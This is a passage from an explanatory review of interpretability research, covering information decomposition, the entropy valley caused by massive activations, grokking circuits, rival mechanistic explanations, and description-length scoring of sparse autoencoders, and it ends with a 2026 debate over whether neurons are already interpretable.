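Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce each head's output vector to its length, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A head that carries "piano" and one that carries "drum" look the same if their vectors are equally long. The method also considers only pairs of heads, so it can miss information available only from three or more heads together.

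The choice of definition could matter too. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas, describing the same study, say it used the smaller of the two sources' mutual information values. (Rosas is an author of both papers.) Both definitions give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for two copied bits. Repeating the ranking with Bertschinger and colleagues' definition would show whether the core depends on how copied bits are counted.

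### Synergy between agents

The copy example is especially relevant to a test for emergence that Riedl and Rosas recommend. They call a system emergent when the whole carries information that its parts don't carry separately. Their test takes the current states of two parts as the sources and the pair's joint future state as the target, and positive synergy indicates that the system has a capacity for emergence. The test gives 1 bit of synergy even for two agents that never communicate and each repeat their own random bit, because their joint future state is a copy of two independent sources.

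In the main experiment, Riedl put language models in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number without seeing the others' proposals, and the group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. Riedl found significant synergy and checked that it didn't come merely from each agent's tendency to repeat itself. He also tried a second definition of redundancy, but both definitions have the copy problem.

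Riedl intervened on the groups by randomly assigning different instructions. Asking agents to think about what the others might do made the groups' behaviour more stable. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did. The experiment is evidence about the effect of the instructions, but it doesn't establish that this combination caused the success.

### Repetition in written reasoning

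Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply the decomposition to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The sources are the current step and all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. They classify the current step as repetitive if the information these sources carry about the answer is mostly redundant.

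A decomposition needs many examples, so they have another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. A separate text encoder turns every step into a vector, so the analysis never uses the activations of the model that did the reasoning. They sort the vectors into ten clusters and then apply Bertschinger and colleagues' definition.

On a dataset in which annotators had marked redundant steps, the method classified 61.9% of steps correctly, versus 51.6% for direct comparison of the steps' vectors and 48.4% for an earlier information measure. On a set of school mathematics problems, the number of repetitive steps in a solution also correlated with the solution's length, at 0.73 to 0.95. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer solutions usually have more steps to count.

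The researchers also tested the effect of errors by adding random numbers to one step of a problem with the steps 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. That step's unique information about the answer fell, as their theorem predicts. But they kept the other steps and the final answer unchanged, so the test did not measure how a model responds to an error.

In another experiment, they trained a model on solutions with different amounts of repetition. Less repetitive examples led to shorter reasoning with similar accuracy. This result supports using the measure to choose training data, although the less repetitive examples were probably also shorter. To find out whether a model relies on a particular step, a researcher would have to change that step and let the model continue from there.

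## Two phenomena with both an entropy account and a mechanism

Researchers have offered both information-theoretic and mechanistic accounts of two phenomena in neural networks, so the two kinds of account can be compared directly. One is a sharp fall in matrix-based entropy in the middle layers of language models. The other is grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

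### The entropy valley

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured the matrix-based entropy of each prompt's token vectors in every layer of several models. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the entropy fell steeply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. This valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture also had a valley, but in BERT, which reads text in both directions, entropy stayed high in every layer.

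Skean and colleagues interpreted the valley as an information bottleneck. They proposed that training a model to predict what comes next leads its middle layers to filter out irrelevant detail and keep what is useful. As evidence, they used the activations of a single layer to summarize each text in 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. The best middle layer beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already suggested that Llama 3's middle layers discard irrelevant details, based on a correlation of −0.43 between their entropy and the model's performance on a test of general knowledge.

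Skean and colleagues also found that entropy was only slightly reduced in the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks, but dropped steeply when the network added those outputs to the residual stream. They took this as a sign that the addition filters information, but left the underlying cause to future research.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to the first token of the prompt. In the middle layers of many language models, a few of this token's activations, called massive activations, are thousands of times larger than normal. They make the first token's vector far longer than the others, and matrix-based entropy gives long vectors much more weight because it uses squared singular values.

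Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each direction has an equal share of the total squared length, so the entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer, its squared length is 10,000, while those of the other 99 vectors add up to 99. One direction then has 99% of the total, and the entropy drops to 0.14 bits, although 99 of the 100 vectors are unchanged.

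| Length of the first vector | Its share of the total squared length | Entropy of all 100 vectors | Entropy of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.64 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 4.30 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.14 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 bits | 6.63 bits |

Lengthening the vector is reversible, so it destroys no information. In most transformers it doesn't even change the next block's input, which normalisation makes the same in all four rows.

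Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. The largest squared singular value is the most that all the vectors together extend along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction they extend by M + αR, so

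σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The largest direction's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R).

For a given p, the entropy is highest when the other r − 1 directions share the remainder equally, which gives the bound

H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1).

With M = 10,000, R = 99, α = 0 and r = 100, the bound is 0.14 bits. It matches the actual entropy because the other vectors in the example share the remainder equally. In Pythia-410M, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle layers, where M was far larger than αR. The length of one vector can therefore account for nearly all of the valley.

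### Removing the massive activation

Many attention heads also put most of their weight on the first token and copy almost nothing from it. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to copy must still put its weight somewhere. Researchers call a token that receives this spare weight an attention sink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in six models, the first token's vector grew longer, the entropy fell and attention sinks appeared at about the same depth. Changes in the vector's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

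They then removed the first-layer MLP block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, leaving its contributions to all the other tokens in place. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (The paper gives these figures in bits, but its graphs label the entropy as normalised, so the figures are probably fractions of the maximum. In the example, 0.14 bits is also about 0.02 of the maximum.) The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others. Normally, the first token is a sink for 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers, but after the intervention it was a sink for none of them.

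Other models reach the same entropy differently. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages, and eliminating the valley required removing all of them. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for every token and then shortens all but the first. The entropy depends only on the resulting imbalance, so it can't be used to tell whether a model lengthened one vector or shortened the rest.

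Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP block multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its inputs. For a few coordinates of the output, the result is roughly

λ(s · h)²,

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token with ten times as much of its vector along s gets a value 100 times as large. Most tokens have almost nothing in that direction.

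The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The large values then stay in the residual stream until one or more blocks near the end of the network add values of the opposite sign. The values that the blocks in between add to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

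This also helps explain what Skean and colleagues found. The blocks in the middle of the network have ordinary outputs, but adding them to a stream that already contains a huge value gives a sum with very low entropy, even if the addition filters nothing out.

### What remains of the compression account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a broader theory on these results. They divide a language model into three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and largely stop mixing, and late layers refine the prediction. As evidence, they found that attention became much more concentrated when the massive activations appeared. Layers between 25% and 75% of the way through a model also gave the best summaries of texts, while predictions of the next token kept improving until the end.

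The ablation shows that one MLP contribution causes the low entropy and the attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B, which supports part of this theory. It doesn't show that the middle layers discard redundant information, or that low entropy is why they summarise texts well. To test the claim about summaries, researchers would have to remove the massive activation and see whether the summaries got worse.

Matrix-based entropy is a poor test of the first claim because, in the middle layers, it depends very little on tokens other than the first. In the example, if the first vector is 100 times longer than the other 99, and those all collapse onto a single direction perpendicular to it, the entropy falls only from 0.14 to 0.08 bits. A better test would leave out the first token or scale all the vectors to the same length. Conklin and colleagues' soft entropy scales the vectors this way, so one very long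 vector can't produce the compression they reported during training.

Several papers from 2026 also cast doubt on a simple link between low entropy and good summaries. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. They also trained probes to identify each token, and measured performance on many of the same kinds of task as Skean and colleagues. The activations often represented both wording and meaning poorly around 40% to 60% of the way through the models, where entropy was at its lowest or just starting to rise again. The best layers came later. One model had a similar dip in quality although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy can't fully explain the dip.

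In Evo, a model trained on DNA, massive activations appear at layer 11. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10 for predicting drug resistance, just before the entropy falls. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) interprets entropy in the opposite way from Skean and colleagues, looking for informative layers among those with high entropy. Researchers can disagree about whether high or low entropy is a good sign because they can't tell from entropy alone what information the network has kept.

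The valley may not be necessary for good predictions either. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attention sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only inside attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
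| A bounded function applied to each activation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The models without very large activations predicted text at least as well as the standard one, and they still had attention sinks. If their entropy also stays high in the middle layers, then a model can predict text just as well without the entropy valley. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) gives some support for this. Its design, which has narrower middle layers, avoids the near-zero entropy of the ordinary design and assigns a higher probability to the correct token through much of the network. However, the paper still treats near-zero entropy as a general collapse of the token representations, when a single very long vector could also produce it.

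These results also limit what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues can conclude about attention sinks. Their ablation shows that LLaMA3 8B depends on a massive activation to form its sinks, but other networks can learn to form them without one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to how attention heads are trained that also suppresses massive activations but not sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) traces the sinks in one task to the rule that attention weights add up to 1. In that task, the model has to combine earlier tokens when it sees a trigger and output zero otherwise. It needs a sink to do this under the usual rule, but not if the weights are free to be zero.

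### The algorithm behind grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers that learned simple mathematical operations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training example right but still failed on most other pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the pairs it hadn't trained on rose to nearly 100%.

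Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and activations and found that the network turns addition into rotation:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these values into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
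3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
4. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

A 12-hour clock shows why one frequency isn't enough. On this clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. If each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, the correct answer scores cos(0°) = 1, but 3 scores cos(30°) = 0.87, nearly as high. At a second frequency, where each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, 2 scores 1 again and 3 scores −0.87, so their totals are 2 and 0. No wrong answer totals more than 1. With 113 possible answers and a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies for the correct answer to score clearly higher than the rest.

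Interventions confirmed that the network relies on this algorithm. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. When they removed nearly everything else, the loss, or prediction error, fell by 70%. The algorithm also specifies ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

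Later work found related algorithms in other networks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives the weights of a simpler network mathematically, and that network also adds waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, for which sines and cosines are not enough.

### When the network learned it

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually during training before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the network builds the algorithm. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when they remove those frequencies. Memorised answers don't depend much on any small set of frequencies, so excluded loss stays low while the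 network relies on memorisation and rises as it shifts to the algorithm.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training error and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test error stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test error dropped suddenly, and the weights became much smaller |

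The network had therefore been building the algorithm for about 8,000 epochs before its test performance jumped. The jump came as the network removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. In their experiments, networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

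These measures explain the delay better than they predict it. The researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network would use before they could calculate either measure, and they acknowledge that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) avoids the need to know the frequencies by adding up the algorithm's contribution over all possible ones, but a researcher still has to know the type of algorithm. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers also still couldn't explain how training produces these algorithms in as much detail as they could explain the algorithms themselves.

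### Synergy during grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, wanted a measure that doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm. They trained networks with 250 hidden neurons, and no attention, to add numbers modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activations, then calculated the O-information of every combination of groups. For n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, it is

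Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

Ω is positive when there is more redundancy than synergy, and negative when there is less. Three copies of one fair bit give Ω = 1, and two independent fair bits with their XOR give Ω = −1. Ω measures only the balance between the two, so using it avoids the dispute over how to define redundancy. Clauw and colleagues took the highest value of Ω among all the combinations as the network's redundancy and the lowest as its synergy.

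With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy peaked early in training, then fell while redundancy and test accuracy rose. The researchers interpret the peak as the emergence of a group of neurons that can generalise, and the fall as the removal of unnecessary interactions. With a weaker weight decay of 0.1, the network took longer to generalise, and synergy rose, collapsed and rose again before it did. The researchers connect this pattern with the longer delay.

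Clauw and colleagues also propose that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking. The peak appeared in the networks with weight decay of 0.1 and 2.0, which grokked, while networks with weight decay of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. This is weak evidence, because very strong weight decay may have stopped those networks from learning much at all, in which case many other measures would also have distinguished them from the networks that grokked. Clauw and colleagues call for statistical tests and a wider range of models.

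In a preliminary causal test, they trained only the synergistic neurons, with all others set to zero. With weight decay of 2.0, this smaller network grokked sooner than the original. But in the networks with a clear early peak, the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone. The test therefore gives little evidence that synergy made the chosen neurons special.

None of these figures identifies the algorithm. The O-information here describes only how the hidden neurons relate to one another, and its formula contains neither the two numbers nor their sum. The researchers also used an estimator that works from correlations between pairs of variables, so its estimate of synergy in the XOR example would be zero.

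A network can solve this task with at least two algorithms. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found "clock" and discovered another, which they called "pizza". A network can also use several algorithms in parallel. Clauw and colleagues did not compare networks that use different algorithms, so it is unknown whether synergy would differ between them.

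### Finding, dating and explaining

Matrix-based entropy was most useful for finding the valley. Skean and colleagues used it to compare whole layers across very different models without knowing what any component did, and their measurements inside each layer suggested that the residual stream was involved. But the valley was explained by MLP blocks lengthening the first token's vector. Researchers can also use that explanation to predict how changing the vector's length will change the entropy. The information bottleneck account gave no such prediction, and most of the entropy drop can occur without any loss of information.

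Researchers discovered grokking from the networks' test accuracy, without using synergy. But an early peak in synergy might let them predict that a network is about to generalise, whereas Nanda and colleagues could date the start of circuit formation only after training had finished. They also wrote that larger models need measures that aren't tied to one task. Synergy is a candidate because researchers can calculate it without first working out the network's algorithm. To test it, they could fix a threshold in advance, forecast which new networks will grok and when, and check whether synergy predicts this better than simpler measures such as the size of the weights.

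## Choosing between rival mechanistic explanations

Nanda and colleagues supported their account of modular addition by removing the frequencies they had identified and showing that performance collapsed. But passing a test supports an explanation only if its rivals would have failed it. Researchers can check every candidate explanation in very small networks, and a surprising number pass.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

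In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit in the network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the recorded activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

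The algorithm-first search started with an algorithm that builds XOR from simpler gates and tried to match each gate to a group of neurons. It accepted a match if every interchange intervention gave the result that the algorithm predicted. The search covered only two algorithms, but both passed, with 159 different matches in total.

There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activation can take more than two values. For example, the neuron that adds A and B is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as a 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5.

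When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

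These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network of the same size, the paper lists every match. The circuit-first search gave 114,230 readings, but only 4 of 56 algorithms passed the intervention test, with 12 matches in total. All 12 assign AND, or its opposite, to the same neuron, and assign OR, or its opposite, to one or both of the other neurons in the first layer. Two of the four algorithms differ only in which activations they label 0 and which 1. None of the four uses A AND NOT B, which Network 2 used in the earlier comparison. In this case, the interventions left little doubt about what the first layer computes, although they did not settle which of two redundant neurons to include.

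### When the translation does the computing

Causal abstraction lets researchers translate a layer's activations into new coordinates before swapping values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task.

The second adding network shows how this can happen. It adds b and c first, so the program S = a + b, y = S + c failed most swaps. If its hidden layer holds a, h = b + c, and a spare copy of b that doesn't affect the output neuron, a researcher could translate these activations into new coordinates: S = a + b, c = h − b, and b.

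1. For the input (1, 2, 3), the activations are (1, 5, 2), which translate to (3, 3, 2).
2. The researcher replaces S with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 9), which gives (9, 3, 2).
3. This translates back to the activations (7, 5, 2).
4. The output neuron adds the first two and gets 12, as the program predicts.

The same translation works for every swap, so the program now scores 100%, even though the network still adds b and c first.

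The proof extends this idea to other algorithms. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from them, compute the value of each variable in the algorithm, and store these values in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the later layers give the output the algorithm requires.

The theorem has five assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs, though the list can be infinite, as it is for all possible texts. No layer can give two different inputs the same activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports for transformers. Every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Finally, the network must solve the task.

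Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice, even when the last assumption fails. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second. They trained a reversible neural network to translate the activations of Pythia models of several sizes. The algorithm matched perfectly in models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

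On another task, networks had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When translations were limited to rotations, which are linear, two algorithms matched the early layers much better than the third. With non-linear translations, this difference disappeared. But another algorithm, which only copied the first input, scored about 50% with every kind of translation. The researchers think their translation network was too small to find the match that the theorem guarantees.

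Researchers can't use exact mutual information to tell a trained language model from an untrained one, because reversible recoding doesn't change it. Similarly, without limits on the translation, an untrained model can seem to implement the same algorithm as a trained one. To learn anything about the network, researchers have to limit the decoder when they measure information and the translation when they test for an algorithm. The causal method still has one advantage over a probe, because an interchange intervention also tests the effect on the output.

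### Three ways to respond

The simplest response is to allow only linear translations. This is reasonable if networks store variables as directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues found that linear matches followed a model's performance during training more closely than non-linear ones, but they also cite evidence that networks store some variables non-linearly. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and researchers never settled this problem for probes either.

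A linear translation doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. The translation in the adding example uses only addition and subtraction. It isn't a rotation, but a rotation can give nearly the same result. If the spare neuron holds 10b instead of b, a suitable rotation gives 11.94 for the same swap, which rounds to 12.

Another response is to test the translation on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear translation did badly on the new names. This test helps catch translations that memorise, but the translation in the adding example passes it because it works for any numbers. Removing the spare neuron exposes the problem, since an explanation should not depend on a neuron that the network doesn't use. Without that neuron, the network still adds correctly, but the same swap gives 9 instead of 12.

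Researchers could also accept several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. It adds that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want it to predict or control a network. Accepting both explanations seems right for two algorithms that differ only in their labels. But "a + b first" and "b + c first" predict different results when researchers change h, so they can test which is correct.

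### Do two networks share an explanation?

Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations, meaning algorithms described at a chosen level of detail, equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two networks share an interpretation before anyone knows what it is. The similarity score that separated sorting from duplicate-finding in Sun and Toneva's experiments estimates this kind of equivalence.

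Sun and Toneva also applied the score to GPT-2 and Pythia models that completed sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that models within each family use similar circuits, but that the circuits differ between the two families. They made ten variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

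However, the method shares the earlier problems. It compares activations up to a linear map, which assumes something about how networks store information. It also needs a known circuit to make the variants, so if several circuits pass the usual tests, the result might depend on which one the researchers start from.

### Scoring a circuit in bits

Information theory can also help researchers judge mechanistic explanations. To test a proposed circuit, they can run the full model, then run it again with everything outside the circuit removed or replaced. They can then measure how faithfully the circuit reproduces the full model's predictions by computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence of those predictions from the circuit's.

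For example, suppose two circuits try to reproduce a model's predictions after "touched the".

| Next word | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| lid | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Any other word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Divergence from the full model | 0 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.25 bits |

Both circuits predict "keys", so a test that checks only the most likely word can't distinguish them. Circuit 2 gives "keys" a higher probability, but Circuit 1 is a better account of this model, whose predictions are often uncertain. Researchers usually average the divergence over many prompts. Because it is never negative, errors on different prompts can't cancel out.

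Researchers want a circuit to be small as well as have a low divergence from the full model, because the full model has zero divergence from itself but explains nothing. The divergence can change with the prompts and with what researchers put in place of the missing components. All 85 XOR circuits gave the right answer for every input, so a score based on those answers couldn't be used to choose between them.

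### The description length of features

Description length combines accuracy and simplicity in a single score. Researchers have applied it to sparse autoencoders. The encoder determines which dictionary features are active and how strongly, and the decoder adds up the corresponding vectors to approximate the activation.

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. But the number of active features is a poor measure of simplicity, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation needs only one active feature at a time, even though it lists examples without explaining them.

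A description-length score counts the bits needed to describe the active features, plus the bits needed to correct the remaining error. For illustration, suppose one feature is active in a dictionary of 16. Identifying it takes 4 bits, and we can assume that recording its strength takes another 4.

| Active features | Bits for the features | Bits for the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
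| 3 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

The third feature is worth including because it uses 8 bits and saves 14. The next five use 40 bits and save only 6. The dictionary also takes bits to describe, but as with a probe, those bits hardly matter in a large dataset.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, simplify this by comparing autoencoders with the same error. If L features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

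L(B + log₂ D).

An existing autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. Sending which features are active and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison is slightly biased towards the autoencoder because the autoencoder's description captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

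At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits, 1,999 to name the entry and 7 to give its strength. The paper gives 13,993, which is the product of those two numbers rather than their sum. Either way, the autoencoder with 65 active features has the shorter description.

Description length can also help decide when to split a feature. Suppose A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder could use one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option has fewer active features on average, 0.75 instead of 1. But coding the features separately takes a total of 2.43 bits with three features and only 2 bits with two. If A and B always occur together, a single combined feature is better because it takes 1 bit instead of 2.

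Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits. Among autoencoders with the same error, the one with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which many digits could share. Sparser autoencoders had features resembling whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had features resembling small fragments. People see strokes as the most natural parts of a digit, but this is a single test on simple images, and natural parts may be harder to recognise in a language model.

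A short description isn't always understandable either, as the zip file example showed, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately and add up the results. A feature might still describe activations that the network ignores. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the error as how much worse the model's predictions get when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

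Scoring an explanation in bits is different from offering an entropy as the explanation. The autoencoder explains an activation by listing the active features and their vectors, and the 1,405 bits measure the length of that explanation. Similarly, a divergence of 0.04 bits shows that a circuit reproduces a model's predictions well, but the description of the circuit explains those predictions.

### The debate about readable neurons

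Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire challenged this explanation in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean".

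Cammarata had helped make the case for superposition. One well-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Both descriptions fit the original images, but the new one also fits other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

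thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's main estimates for Qwen3-32B, a large language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

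As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and methods, so they don't show a jump from one to the other. They are also preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and that a technical paper is still to come.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on grokking and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that some of its example neurons still seem to have several meanings. A broad enough label can cover almost anything a neuron responds to, but broader labels are less useful for predicting what the neuron will respond to.

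Nanda also worries that researchers can't be sure they know everything a neuron does. A neuron that detects pointed objects might have a different role when another neuron is also active. Even if Cammarata's labels are right, they mostly describe what makes each neuron respond. To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine, and test that account with interventions.
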